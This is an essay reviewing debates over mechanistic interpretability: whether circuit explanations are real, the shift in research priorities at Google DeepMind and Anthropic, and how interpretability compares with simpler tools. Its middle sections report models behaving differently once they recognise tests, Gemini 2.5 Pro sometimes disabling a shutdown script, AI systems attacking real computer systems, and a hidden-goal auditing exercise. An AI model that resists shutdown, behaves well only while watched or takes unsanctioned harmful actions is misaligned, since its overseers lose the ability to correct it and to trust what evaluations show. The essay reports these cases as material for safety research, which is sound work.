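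The best reply to doubts about an explanation is a successful prediction. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would make their small model miscount brackets. They could do so because their circuit described how the model computes its answer, not only which examples activate each part. An explanation can also show its own limits, as the error nodes did in the attribution graph for the request to Haiku in scrambled spelling.

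In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend mechanistic interpretability on more theoretical grounds. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations, and that researchers can extract these explanations and define precisely how well they fit a model. If so, an explanation of a circuit can be right or wrong, and tests can show which. This would answer the objection that circuits are only stories people tell about networks, but researchers would still have to test case by case whether an explanation extends to unusual inputs.

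### Changes of direction at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems where it could measure progress. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed "far out of reach" to the team, which was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, which is large models acting as agents in complex environments and reasoning at length.

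Their main example is a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction that represented this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction could have contained something that encourages bad behaviour, though Nanda and colleagues doubt it. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Reading the model's written reasoning was enough to suggest that conflicting instructions had confused it, and it always complied once the prompt said that shutdown took priority.

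Nanda and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, they are giving up on complete reverse-engineering. They say it should still be one bet among many, and they cannot rule out that it will work with more time. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

A year later, Anthropic's team reported a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main focus had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction. The newer work includes the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts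 a model represents at its intermediate layers without tracing how it computed them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that AI systems have recently taken unwanted actions in several cases, such as attacking real computer systems, and researchers had to find out why. Another is that written reasoning may become less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking. The simple method that worked for Gemini's shutdown script may therefore work less often in future, which would make methods that examine a model's internals more valuable, whether or not they involve circuits.

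### Whether circuits are real and whether to look for all of them

These changes of direction are evidence about whether complete circuit accounts are the best use of effort, though people often cite them as evidence that circuits are an illusion. Google DeepMind's team accepts that networks have legible structure, and its decision is also informed evidence about how difficult complete accounts are to produce. Anthropic's team based its decision on what is urgent. Neither decision shows that the circuits for induction or indirect objects are wrong.

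Hendrycks and Hiscott claim both that the returns from interpretability have been roughly nonexistent and that this is because researchers mistakenly assume simple mechanisms exist to be found. One of their examples, the failure of saliency maps, is evidence only against a single tool. These maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model, but in one 2020 test they hardly changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. The BERT neuron is closer to evidence against the mechanisms themselves, because its supposed function disappeared on new data.

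Cammarata writes that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be "far better than I'd feared", because researchers can study a network's own neurons directly and use AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. Cammarata also calls a retrained version of InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network that feels mostly understood. If this holds for language models, the parts are real and labelling them is practical, but it would not follow that anyone can assemble them into explanations of most behaviours, or that doing so would work better than simpler tools. Goodfire also has a commercial stake in the question. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

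Comparisons with simpler tools have had mixed results so far. In the tests by Shone and Dunlap, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in further-trained models, and helped to show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. Legible parts seem most useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Nanda and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about sparse autoencoders.

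Some critics think such comparisons are the wrong way to decide. One reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that scientists can rarely say in advance how a major discovery will be useful, and that choosing work by its expected impact steers them away from such discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, even if it explains nothing. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but disagree among themselves about how many. They also point out that a measurable task can test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal had to find it. For a claimed circuit, the task can simply be to predict what an intervention will do and then try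 it.
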